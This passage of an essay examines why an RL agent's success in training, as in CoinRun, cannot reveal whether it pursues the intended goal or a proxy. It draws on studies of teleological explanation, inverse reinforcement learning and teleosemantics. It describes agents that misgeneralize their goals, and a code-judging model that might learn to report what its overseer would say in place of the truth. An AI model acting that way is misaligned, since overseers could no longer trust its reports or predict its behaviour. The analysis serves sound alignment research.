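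The middle case is harder to explain. Sally would not have enlarged the caves if the echoes hadn't made large caves popular, so this story satisfies Wright's condition that a thing is there because of its effect. But only half of the answers accepted the purpose. Lombrozo and Carey's second experiment helps show whether the other people had missed the connection. In it, 32 students read similar stories, including one about a genetic engineer whose gophers have pointy claws. The claws damage the roots of weeds, which makes the gophers sell well, but he doesn't know that this is the reason. Most students agreed that he probably wouldn't have given all his gophers pointy claws if the claws didn't damage roots. Across the stories, people accepted statements of this kind 81% of the time but accepted the purpose only 53%. Many of them understood that the effect had shaped the feature but didn't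 think it explained the feature.

People don't seem to need someone to have intended an effect before they accept it as a purpose. Lombrozo and Carey tested this with a story about lemurs whose large eyes help them catch bugs in dim light. In one version, anthropologists had bred the lemurs for large eyes, and in the other, natural selection had produced them. Across this and two similar pairs of stories, people accepted the purpose 78% of the time after deliberate breeding and 94% after natural selection, a difference that was not statistically significant.

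Natural selection and deliberate design are both familiar patterns, while an engineer copying a popular feature without knowing why it is popular is more of an isolated case. So in the fourth experiment, some people read about two other features that the engineer had copied in the same way before they read about the claws. Acceptance of the purpose rose from 58% to 81%. Reading several accident stories in a row had no such effect (3 of 18 people accepted the purpose, compared with 3 of 12 in the first experiment), so the increase did not come from reading about functions repeatedly.

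In the last experiment, people who accepted an explanation by purpose also thought it more plausible that something similar would happen again. Their average rating was 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.50 for people who rejected the explanation. This result agrees with the earlier ones but is weaker, because the difference was only just significant in a one-sided test with 36 people. Lombrozo and Carey conclude that most people accept an explanation by purpose only if the function helped to bring the thing about and did so through a process that follows a general pattern.

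Of the three cave stories, the one in which Sally copies what is popular looks most like reinforcement learning, which doesn't need to represent why a reward came. If people treat the two cases alike, general knowledge about training might not help them much. The gopher experiment suggests that knowing a general pattern, such as that training usually strengthens whatever earns reward, would make "it runs right because that gets the coin" sound *more* acceptable. To doubt that explanation, people would need to know specifically that the coin never moved.

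Knowing the designers' intentions could also mislead people. People readily accepted purposes in the design stories, and the designers of the CoinRun agent did intend it to get the coin. But Sally enlarged the caves herself, while an agent's designers leave its policy to the training algorithm. Their intentions are part of the agent's history but not a reliable guide to what it learned.

### Explanations as guides to new cases

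Lombrozo and Carey propose a reason why people should care about both causes and general patterns. Their idea, "Explanation for Export", suggests that the purpose of an explanation is to give people information they can use in new cases to predict or change what happens. A forest fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people explain it by the unattended campfire because campfires vary from one occasion to the next and oxygen is nearly always there. Similarly, a function is worth mentioning if it made a difference to how the thing came about and would probably make a difference again.

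Some later work supports this idea. In *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo told 412 people about invented organisms and objects and asked them to rate explanations of their features. One was a microorganism that rises to the surface of the sea by day. Its light-sensitive receptors cause it to rise, and rising replenishes its oxygen. People who expected to make predictions from functions rated explanations by purpose at 7.49 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.57 for people who expected to make predictions from causes. For explanations by mechanism, the first group's average was 6.64 and the second's was 7.44. The differences are modest, but they suggest that an observer who expects to predict an agent's behavior from its mechanism might find an explanation by its supposed purpose slightly less satisfying.

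Accepting a purpose also affects what people predict. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, described invented plants, animals and artifacts, such as the "narp", a plant whose speckled pattern is caused by a gene and attracts butterflies, which help with pollination. In the first of two experiments, 252 people learned about an item like this and explained the feature in their own words. They then judged whether other kinds of thing that shared either the cause or the function would also have some further property, such as the pattern's high contrast.

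People who had explained the feature by its function were more likely to extend the property to things with the same function. Explaining it by mechanism had a similar but weaker effect for things with the same mechanism. Everyone had received the same facts about the gene and the butterflies, so the difference didn't come from what people knew. It also appeared in the second experiment, where Lombrozo and Gwynne supplied the explanation or prompted people to think in terms of one kind of explanation. This suggests that the explanation a person adopts affects which new cases they treat as similar.

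Treating a good fit as evidence of purpose could lead people to mispredict what a misgeneralizing agent will do. Someone who thinks the agent runs to reach the coin will probably see a level with the coin in the middle as no different from the others, and expect the agent to stop there, while someone who explains the running by the position of the wall, or by a habit of moving right, will expect it to continue past the coin.

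Predicting from a purpose usually works well. In the review *Function, goals and intention*, Kelemen (1999) notes that seeing things as designed for a purpose helps people predict how they will behave. Liquin and Lombrozo quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of an alarm clock. Anyone who recognizes one can predict that it will ring at the set time without knowing how it works. The prediction depends on the assumption that the clock works as its makers intended, and that assumption is what is in doubt with a trained policy. Liquin and Lombrozo also mention a study by Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010), in which encouraging people to think about functions made them overestimate how well they understood mechanisms. An observer who attributes a purpose to an agent may therefore be overconfident about how it works.

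### What a thing is for and why it is there

People sometimes say what a thing is for without meaning to explain anything. Joo, Yousif and Knobe tested this in *Teleology beyond explanation* with stories about objects whose use had changed. In one, manufacturers made metal tubes as drinking straws, but everyone in a town later agreed to use them only as windchimes. The researchers asked 800 people either what the objects were for or what explained their features, and had them rate possible answers from 0 to 7. The original purpose scored higher as an explanation of the features (4.92, against 3.09 for the new purpose), but the new purpose scored slightly higher as an account of what the objects were for (4.36 against 3.88).

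In further experiments, people were more willing to say that a thing was for its new purpose if the community used it that way, if the community agreed that it should, and if the thing did the job well. Surprisingly, fit made no significant difference. To separate fit from success, Joo and colleagues described accidents such as one in which five chemicals got into a batch of charcoal crayons. In the story, people then tried using the crayons for an invented job, "pyrronifying", which requires something that burns bright yellow. The versions varied in whether the chemicals were exactly the ones that normally produce this color and, separately, in whether the crayons did the job well or badly. Success raised the average rating from 1.46 to 3.19, whether or not the chemicals were the right ones.

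This limits what the fit account can explain. Fit may influence whether people think a purpose explains a thing, but not whether they think the thing is for that purpose. But the experiment used a narrow kind of fit, the match between an object's ingredients and a made-up task. Someone watching an agent play sees only its behavior, which makes it hard to tell suiting the purpose from succeeding at it.

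The distinction is useful for talking about AI systems. "This agent is for getting coins" can accurately describe what its designers want and what it does well. It doesn't follow that the coin explains each move to the right, let alone that the agent will look for a coin that has moved. People can express all three claims as "its goal is the coin", so the claims are easy to confuse.

### People watching machines learn

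There is less research on how people attribute goals to AI systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of seeing AI systems as human, notes that people readily attribute agency and intentions even to very simple non-human things if they behave in the right way. Chatbots are an especially clear case. In the "ELIZA effect", named after a 1960s program, users credit a computer with understanding or empathy because of superficial features of its language. The overview also discusses Dennett's "intentional stance", which means interpreting a system's behavior as rationally directed by information and goals wherever this is useful. On CoinRun's training levels, either candidate goal would be useful for interpreting the agent's behavior.

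The closest study to the case of a trained agent is *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), in which people watched videos of reinforcement learning agents at successive stages of training. In the first part, nine people thought aloud while watching an agent learn to cross a frozen lake. Of their 264 separate statements, 23 were about the agent's goals. One was that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. Hilpert and colleagues take this as a sign that people project their own idea of the task onto the agent. They also admit that they encouraged people to see the agent as human, since it looked like an elf and one of the questions was about what was going on in its brain.

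They therefore replaced the elf with robots for the second part. This time, 34 people read a description of the reward, then watched one robot learn to clean a room and another learn to push a box of medication across a table. The pushing robot's reward depended on distance, with a large bonus for delivering the box. Yet the goals people attributed to it included placing the box *safely* for the patient, as well as moving it quickly and accurately. As the robots improved with training, people almost stopped commenting that the robots lacked knowledge, and they rated the robots' goals and knowledge as more relevant to what they saw.

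Telling people what earns reward doesn't seem to stop them from attributing other goals to a robot. The study can't show whether the description makes them do this less, because everyone in the second part received it. The questionnaire also asked directly what goals the robot had, which prompts people to name some. Both robots had learned their tasks by the end, so people had no chance to be wrong about what the robots would do in a changed environment.

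None of these studies tested how people judge an agent whose goal had misgeneralized, or compared observers who knew different facts about its training. Extending the findings from caves, gophers and yugrens to trained agents is an inference, though I think a plausible one, because these agents' behavior suits the intended goal extremely well and most observers know little about how the agents came to behave that way. But Liquin and Lombrozo say it remains to be seen whether people use fit to judge explanations of artifacts and intentional behavior, and a game-playing agent resembles both. People might rely more on what they know about the designers, or on what they themselves would want in the agent's place.

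Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the CoinRun agent on its training levels and asking where it would go if the coin were in the middle of a level. Some people would see only the videos, some would also be told that the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, and others would instead be told that the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. If the earlier results carry over, learning about the reward should make people more confident in the wrong prediction, that the agent will go to the coin, and learning about the coin's position should make them less confident in it.

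## How much can success in training tell an observer about the goal?

Someone watching the CoinRun agent sees its moves and has to work back to a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this kind of reasoning as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it. An observer starts with the actions and asks which goal would have made them likely, using Bayes' rule:

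*P*(goal | actions, environment) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, environment) × *P*(goal | environment)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before the agent moved. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The sign ∝ means the observer scales the results so that the probabilities of all candidate goals add up to 1.

An observer who judges a goal by fit considers only how probable the system's actions are under that goal. Bayes' rule also requires their probability under rival goals, because the actions favor one goal over another only if they are more probable under the first.

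People can make this comparison when they can see the rival goals. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an "alien", a small circle, crossing a maze with three marked places, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. While the path suited A and B equally well, people rated the two about equally, and a single step toward one of them resolved the uncertainty. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to B. If the alien went around the wall instead, people soon rated B less likely, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

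A model that applied Bayes' rule and allowed for occasional changes of goal correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. A simpler rule that used only the latest move correlated at 0.96, so the evidence that people reason about the whole path comes mainly from a small group of trials in mazes with a gap.

The agent's goal is harder to infer in CoinRun for two reasons. First, the coin lies against the end wall, so an observer learns no more from the agent's route than from its destination. Second, the right-hand end isn't labeled as a possible goal. An observer who never considers it has in effect given that hypothesis a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

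### What behavior leaves open

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Given an environment and an agent that behaves optimally in it, the task is to find the reward function the agent is maximizing. Usually many reward functions explain the behavior equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this.

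One kind of ambiguity about an agent's reward is called representational unidentifiability. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the zero point differ. A reward that is the same everywhere is also consistent with any behavior, since it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. No experiment can remove this kind of ambiguity, but it matters little.

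The other is experimental unidentifiability, in which two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in any the observer has seen. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y* is too, and the agent passes through *y* whenever doing so doesn't lengthen its path. Adding walls can settle the question. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, then *y* is rewarding, and the observer also learns something about how the two rewards compare.

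Langosco and colleagues link goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability, in which different goals fit the behavior observed so far but would lead to different behavior in other environments. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are different goals because they call for different behavior when the coin is in the middle of the level. But training included no such level, so neither the observer nor the training algorithm had data that could distinguish them.

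The mathematics makes it clear why more of the same levels don't help. Let *K*(*E*) be the set of reward functions consistent with the agent's behavior in environment *E*. After *n* environments, the candidates that remain are those in

*K*(*E*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ *K*(*E*<sub>2</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *K*(*E*<sub>*n*</sub>)

A new environment shrinks this set only if it rules out a goal that the earlier ones allowed. Another level with the coin at the right-hand end rules out neither goal.

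Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter can eliminate experimental unidentifiability by choosing the right environments. Their procedure assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the most and least rewarding ones. Then, for each other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent would switch. With *d* states and a tolerated error of *ε*, the number of experiments grows only as log(*d*/*ε*). Most experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only put up walls on a 10 × 10 grid. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

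*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions the proof needs for experiments on behavior to identify a goal: the agent observes everything, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. Trained networks often don't meet the assumptions about the agent. The maze-solving network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, for example, may have no single simple goal to identify.

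### A thousand successes and two skipped coins

A made-up example shows how differently training and test behavior count as evidence. Suppose an observer considers only two goals for the CoinRun agent, and gives "coin" a probability of 0.9 and "right end" 0.1. The observer watches the agent play a thousand training levels exactly as an agent with either goal would. The agent then plays two test levels with the coin somewhere in the middle, and skips it both times.

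Suppose an agent that wants the coin would skip it on 5% of such levels, perhaps because an enemy is in the way. An agent that wants to reach the right-hand end would skip it on 70% and run into it by accident on the rest. Each skipped coin is then 14 times as probable if the agent wants the right-hand end as it is if the agent wants the coin.

| Evidence so far | Odds of "coin" to "right end" | Probability of "coin" |
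|---|---|---|
| None | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 training levels | 9 : 1 | 0.90 |
| One skipped coin | 9 : 14 | 0.39 |
| Two skipped coins | 9 : 196 | 0.04 |

The thousand successes show that the agent is skilled, and they rule out goals such as going left or staying alive for as long as possible. But they don't help an observer decide between the two goals being compared. To find out which one the agent has, the observer should count the cases where the two goals would lead to different behavior, rather than the successes.

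The example assumes that the agent's path on each training level is exactly as probable under both goals. If each path were just 1% more probable under "coin", a thousand levels would multiply the odds of "coin" by about 21,000. So an observer should look for small differences in how the agent reaches the end, like the shortcut that the aliens didn't take. The calculation also treats the two skipped coins as independent. If the agent skipped both for the same reason, such as failing to recognize a coin against an unfamiliar background, the second adds much less evidence than the table shows.

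### Whether there is a goal, and which goal it is

It is easy to read too much into the formal test that Langosco and colleagues used on a grid of squares, which compares agents that have goals with devices that follow fixed rules. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed the original version. With equal priors for the two descriptions, the probability that a path *τ* came from an agent is

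*P*(agent | *τ*) = *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) / (*p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) + *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*))

Langosco and colleagues applied this to four types of path on a 20 × 20 grid. In the first two columns of numbers, a lower value means the path is more probable under that description.

| Path | −log *p*<sub>agt</sub> | −log *p*<sub>dev</sub> | *P*(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
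| Misgeneralizing: goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing path and the robust path get the same score. The test correctly classifies both as goal-directed, but *p*<sub>agt</sub> is an average over all the candidate goals, so a high value shows only that at least one of them explains the path well. Langosco and colleagues also require low reward, which shows that the agent isn't successfully pursuing the intended goal but doesn't show what it is pursuing instead.

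Orseau and colleagues give an example of a path that is clearly goal-directed, though the goal is unclear for part of it. A triangle moves around a grid with four colored balloons. It sets off toward the magenta balloon, then turns back and goes down a corridor. Over the whole path, the calculated probability that the triangle is an agent rounds to 1. But for part of the path, the calculation shows only that the triangle is no longer heading for the magenta balloon, not which of the other three is its goal.

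To find out which goal an agent has, Langosco and colleagues would use the posterior

*η*<sub>agt</sub>(*R* | *τ*) ∝ *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ* | *R*) *η*<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

which is Bayes' rule again, with all its requirements. The observer needs a list of candidates that includes the right one, a prior over them, and an estimate of how an agent with each goal would behave. Even then, the answer can be a tie. In the grid experiment, the candidates were every accessible square plus the goal marker, wherever it happened to be, and all had the same prior. During training the marker always sat on one particular square. "Go to that square" and "go to the marker" therefore make every training path equally probable, and the posterior would split evenly between them until someone moved the marker.

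### A theorem about ambiguous training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this kind of tie into a general result about training. Let *U* be the reward that the designers train on and *Ũ* some other reward. They define two relations between them:

- The training environment is *ambiguous* between *U* and *Ũ* if, under all the conditions that occur in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
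- *Ũ* *substantially diverges* from *U* if there are some conditions under which every policy that is best for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*.

Suppose a training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, the method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

To prove this, suppose an agent follows an optimal policy for *Ũ* under all conditions, inside and outside training. Because the training environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for *U* throughout training, so the method may produce it. But *Ũ* diverges from *U*, so under some other conditions the agent does very badly by *U* while it remains optimal for *Ũ*.

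Friedl and colleagues use this result to study honesty. Their example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward in training. The two goals lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Testing which goal the model learned is harder here than in CoinRun, where anyone can move the coin, because the designers need correct labels for code that their own evaluator would get wrong.

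If the engineer made predictable mistakes *during* training, the reward would favor copying them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of environments, every agent that is optimal in training would copy them. This is a different problem, closer to specification gaming, because the feedback itself is wrong.

The theorem about ambiguous training depends mainly on the assumption that the training method may produce *any* agent that is optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues define this in terms of what the method might produce "for all the developers know". Developers who knew that their algorithm reliably produced coin-seeking agents could reject the assumption, and the conclusion would no longer follow. The theorem rules out certainty based on success in training, but it gives no probabilities, so misgeneralization could still be very rare.

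The definition of ambiguity is also strict, since it requires the optimal policies to be identical, and real agents are only roughly optimal. An environment can fail to meet the definition and still allow an agent to learn the wrong goal, as happened with the agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The theorem is therefore less reassuring for designers who think they have avoided the problem.

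*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides an agent's behavior, and derives bounds on what the agent could do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are more useful to an observer than knowing only that failure is possible, because they limit how wrong a prediction can be. But according to Friedl and colleagues, the paper considers only proxies that remain correlated with the real objective when conditions change, and "go right" loses much of its correlation with the coin once the coin can be anywhere.

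### Does the simpler goal deserve a higher prior?

An observer might object that rival goals aren't equally plausible to begin with. Getting the coin is a simple and natural goal for a game-playing agent, so perhaps it is by far the most likely explanation for a thousand successes.

An observer can't avoid some preference for simpler goals. "Get the coin on the first 100,000 levels and avoid it after that" fits the training levels perfectly, and so do endless variations on it. No training level can be evidence against these goals, so only the observer's prior can make them less probable than "get the coin".

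Baker and colleagues make a similar point about detours. If a person wanders a little on the way home, an observer could explain every bend as an errand, and adding errands always improves the fit. In one of their experiments, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal and then predicted its route from a new starting point. When its turns were small or an obstacle explained them, people expected it to go straight to the goal. When it made long detours through the same square from several starting points, they expected it to go through that square again. The participants therefore started by assuming a simple goal but dropped that assumption when the evidence went against it. Their judgments correlated at 0.96 with the predictions of a model that traded off simplicity against fit.

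On CoinRun's training levels, no evidence can overturn an observer's prior about the goal. Orseau and colleagues discuss a prior of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup> for a description *ℓ* bits long, which halves with each extra bit, and note that the prior's effect quickly fades as evidence accumulates. This holds only when the candidate goals predict different evidence; otherwise, the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Two observers who begin with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "coin" will disagree just as much after a thousand training levels. After seeing the agent skip two coins, they will be at 0.04 and 0.0006, and will nearly agree that the coin is not the goal.

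A preference for simplicity can also lead an observer to the wrong goal, because what is simple for a person may not be simple for the network. "Coin" is a single English word, and people know that games often involve collecting things. A network that starts from pixels has to learn to pick out the coin, whereas moving right may require much less learning. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use features that the network is biased toward or because the agent reaches them more often. If that is right, an observer who prefers simple goals should lean toward "right end", and the initial 0.9 was assigned to the wrong goal.

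The prior that matters is therefore the learner's inductive bias, and the observer's sense of what is natural is a poor substitute. Identifying that bias takes experiments, so Brown and Young frame the problem as predicting how an agent will behave in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. They tested each of their agents in more than 250 such environments.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) identifies a further limit on simplicity priors. Behavior results from a goal together with a method of pursuing it, and an observer sees only their combined effect. As *On Controllability of AI* (2020) recounts the result, even a reasonable preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true combination of goal and method from others that are badly wrong about what the agent wants. The observer has to add assumptions that don't come from the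 observations.

This applies to the skipped coins too. An agent that skips a coin may want the right-hand end and be good at getting there, or it may want the coin but pursue it badly because it has learned to expect coins only at the end. The 5% figure in the example rests on the assumption that an agent that wanted the coin would nearly always notice it and go to it, which excludes the second possibility. If the observer thinks such an agent would miss half of all misplaced coins, the first skipped coin lowers the probability of "coin" only from 0.9 to 0.87.

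To work out which figure is right, the observer could check whether the network represents a misplaced coin at all, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, or measure how much more training the agent needs before it starts collecting coins in new places. Watching the agent run past more coins won't distinguish between the figures.

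## What did the training reinforce, and does that settle what the goal is?

If watching an agent for longer can't show which of two goals it has, knowing what happened in its training might. A common summary of the CoinRun result is that training reinforced a proxy. This is true in one sense of "reinforce" and false in another, because the word can mean either rewarding something or strengthening it.

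### What an update strengthens

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly according to how much reward followed each move. In the basic version, when the agent observes *s* and makes move *a*, the network's weights *θ* change by

Δ*θ* = *α* × *A* × ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *s*)

Here *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave to that move, and the gradient ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The advantage, *A*, is how much more reward followed than expected, and *α* sets the size of the step. The update makes a move more likely when the agent observes something similar if the move turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.

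The reward for the coin enters this formula only through *A*, a single number that scales the change to the weights and determines whether that change makes the action more or less likely. Which weights change most depends on the gradient, and therefore on what the network was using to choose the action. The coin also appears in *s* as a patch of pixels, but nothing in the formula marks that patch as the source of the reward.

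An invented example with two cues shows what can follow from this. Suppose an agent chooses only between left and right, and goes right with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = *w*<sub>c</sub>*x*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>d</sub>*x*<sub>d</sub>

The coin cue *x*<sub>c</sub> is 0.2 when the coin is on the right and −0.2 when it is on the left. The direction cue *x*<sub>d</sub> is always 1, since right is the same direction on every level. The size of each value represents how strongly the cue registers in the network, so the direction registers five times as strongly as the coin. Both weights start at zero and have the same learning rate. In training, the coin is always on the right.

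For a move to the right, the gradient for each weight is (1 − *P*) times the strength of its cue. A rewarded move therefore adds *αA*(1 − *P*) × 0.2 to the coin weight and *αA*(1 − *P*) × 1 to the direction weight. The reward is the same in both cases, but the direction weight grows five times as fast. (Moves to the left that turn out worse than expected change the weights in the same ratio.) However long training lasts, the weights are 0.2*k* and *k* for some number *k*, and the total push to the right is

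*z* = (0.2*k* × 0.2) + (*k* × 1) = 0.04*k* + *k*

Direction supplies 1/1.04 of this push, or about 96%. The fivefold difference in strength counts twice, because a strong cue gains weight faster and then pushes harder for each unit of weight. If training stops when the agent goes right 99% of the time, the result is as follows:

| Position of the coin | Push from the coin cue | Push from the direction cue | Probability of going right |
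|---|---|---|---|
| Right, as in training | +0.18 | +4.42 | 99.0% |
| Left | −0.18 | +4.42 | 98.6% |

The coin influences this agent, but far too weakly to turn it around. If the two strengths were swapped, the same levels and rewards would produce an agent that goes left for a coin on the left 98.6% of the time. So a complete list of what earned reward would be the same for two agents that do opposite things when the coin moves.

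The outcome would change if some training levels had the coin on the left. On those levels, a rewarded move to the left raises the coin weight and lowers the direction weight. If half the levels were like this, the changes to the direction weight would largely cancel out, while the changes to the coin weight would add up.

A real network has to build its cues from pixels and doesn't start from zero, so the 96% is not an estimate for CoinRun. We would need experiments to learn how much a cue's salience matters in practice. But the example shows that a policy can come to depend mostly on direction without receiving a reward for direction.

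Training "reinforced a proxy" only in the sense that it strengthened a disposition to go right that hardly depends on the coin. More exactly, it strengthened whatever dispositions led the agent to the coin, whichever cues they used. The game did not reward going right in itself, so an agent that jumped over a coin in the middle of a level and ran on to the end would have received no reward.

"The agent runs right because that gets the coin" is a true account of how the policy arose, and it meets Wright's condition that a thing is there because of its effect. But anyone who uses this explanation to predict where the agent will go when the coin has moved will probably be wrong, because the disposition to run right can remain after running right no longer gets the coin.

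Wright's condition is easy to satisfy. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose, which persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar case that Wright later conceded, in which a man's grip on a pole lets electricity run through him and the current prevents him from letting go. Wright now requires a "virtue etiology", in which the consequence must be good, such as an adaptive effect in the case of natural selection. This requirement rules out the pole case but not the coin, because getting the coin was exactly what counted as good in training.

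### Selection of and selection for

The distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, from the philosophy of biology, helps explain what went wrong. Elliott Sober introduced it in 1984 with a child's toy, which Artiga (2011) describes in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. The toy is a cylinder with three levels separated by two perforated layers, the upper of which has bigger holes. Small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls go in at the top. After the toy is shaken, every ball at the bottom is small and red. There has been selection *of* small balls and *of* red balls, but selection *for* smallness alone, because size determined which balls fell through. A small green ball would also have reached the bottom, but a large red one would not.

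By Sober's definition in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Natural selection has left us with hearts that pump blood and make thumping noises, but there was selection only for pumping.

On CoinRun's training levels, a successful run ended with the agent touching the coin and arriving beside the wall. The program rewards only touching the coin, so there was selection for reaching the coin and merely selection of reaching the wall. This doesn't settle whether the agent's goal is the coin. What a process selects for explains why something got through, but leaves open what else got through with it. Sober's toy sorts balls by size, yet the balls that reach the bottom also share a color. Likewise, the agent may have learned a rule for moving that depends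 little or not at all on the coin.

Running right is also unlike redness or thumping, because it helped bring about the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a biological example of this kind of causal chain. A gene in antelopes changes the shape of their hemoglobin, which increases their uptake of oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where the richer summer pasture improves their health and their chances of reproducing. Each effect contributed to the gene's success, so there was selection for all of them. In the same way, running right led to the coin, and the coin led to the reward. There was selection for both running right and getting the coin, so we can't use the distinction to choose between them.

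Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected the distinction. As Sober recounts, they argued that natural selection cannot favor one of two perfectly correlated traits over the other, because it has no mind to tell them apart and there are no laws about selection for traits. They accepted that an experimenter can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Sober replies that biologists can, at least in principle, do the same with hearts by stopping the pumping while keeping the noise, or by muffling the noise. In the laboratory, they can knock out one of two correlated genes and then the other. Although it takes a mind to run these experiments, they uncover causal facts about a mindless process.

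This reply is easier to accept for reinforcement learning than for evolution. In a passage Sober quotes, Fodor considers the idea that claims about the sorting toy rest on a "very local law". CoinRun's reward rule is about as local as a law can be, and anyone can read it in the program to see whether the coin or the wall earned the reward.

In the experiment with a moved coin, the agent's reward falls but its route stays much the same. This confirms that the reward depends on the coin and shows that the policy mostly doesn't. Sober's test is a way to find out what the reward depends on, but someone who wants to predict the agent needs to know what the policy depends on.

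### Frogs, bacteria and the moved coin

Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar problem since the 1980s. Many of them try to explain what an animal's inner states represent in terms of what selection or learning favored, an approach called teleosemantics. Their standard example is the leopard frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. For simplicity, they assume that these are usually flies in the frog's natural surroundings. But the frog can't tell a fly from a pellet and will snap at either. Philosophers disagree about whether the state in its brain represents a fly, in which case the frog is mistaken about the pellet, or something small, dark and moving, in which case it is right.

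The philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which draw them toward magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. In that case the magnets indicated the wrong direction if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they worked perfectly if it is to indicate magnetic north, or just the direction of the local magnetic field.

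In this case, oxygen-free sediment corresponds to the coin, and magnetic north to the right-hand end of the level. The bar magnet shifts the proxy, whereas Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, which the proxy stood in for. Either change separates the two. Replies to the puzzle differ over which link in the chain selection picks out, and so over whether the coin agent makes a mistake.

Some philosophers define what a state represents by the benefit of acting on it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, holds that a state represents whatever condition ensures that the resulting behavior succeeds. A frog gains nothing from a speck of dirt, so its state represents a flying insect. Ruth Millikan similarly argues that the systems in the bacteria that use the magnet's signal need it to point toward less oxygen, whether or not that is north. Likewise, running right was rewarded only when it led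 to the coin. On this reply, the state that sets the agent running means roughly "coin this way", and the agent is mistaken when the coin is somewhere else.

But a fly is useful only if it reaches the frog's stomach, and food in the stomach is useful only if it helps the frog survive and reproduce. Papineau appeals to the *specific* function of each part to avoid the conclusion that the frog represents "reproduction enhancer". The heart's job is to pump, and it has done that even if the lungs fail to put oxygen in the blood. The frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught the insect. By analogy, the coin agent would have done its job by touching the coin, even if a bug then stopped the game from giving the reward.

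Paul Pietroski challenged this approach with an invented creature, the "kimu", that closely resembles the coin agent. Its only enemies are the "snorf", which hunt at dawn and are bad at climbing hills. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things, so they climb hills to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, and the mutation spreads through the population. Papineau's account implies that the kimu's state on seeing red represents something like "free of snorf", even though kimu have never been able to detect a snorf. Papineau accepts this for a creature whose sensitivity to red does nothing except keep it away from snorf, but argues that the state could represent red in a creature that also used it for other things. Whatever the state represents, a kimu would presumably walk toward a red lamp with a snorf standing beside it. We would predict this from the description "it approaches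 red things", but not from "it seeks places free of snorf".

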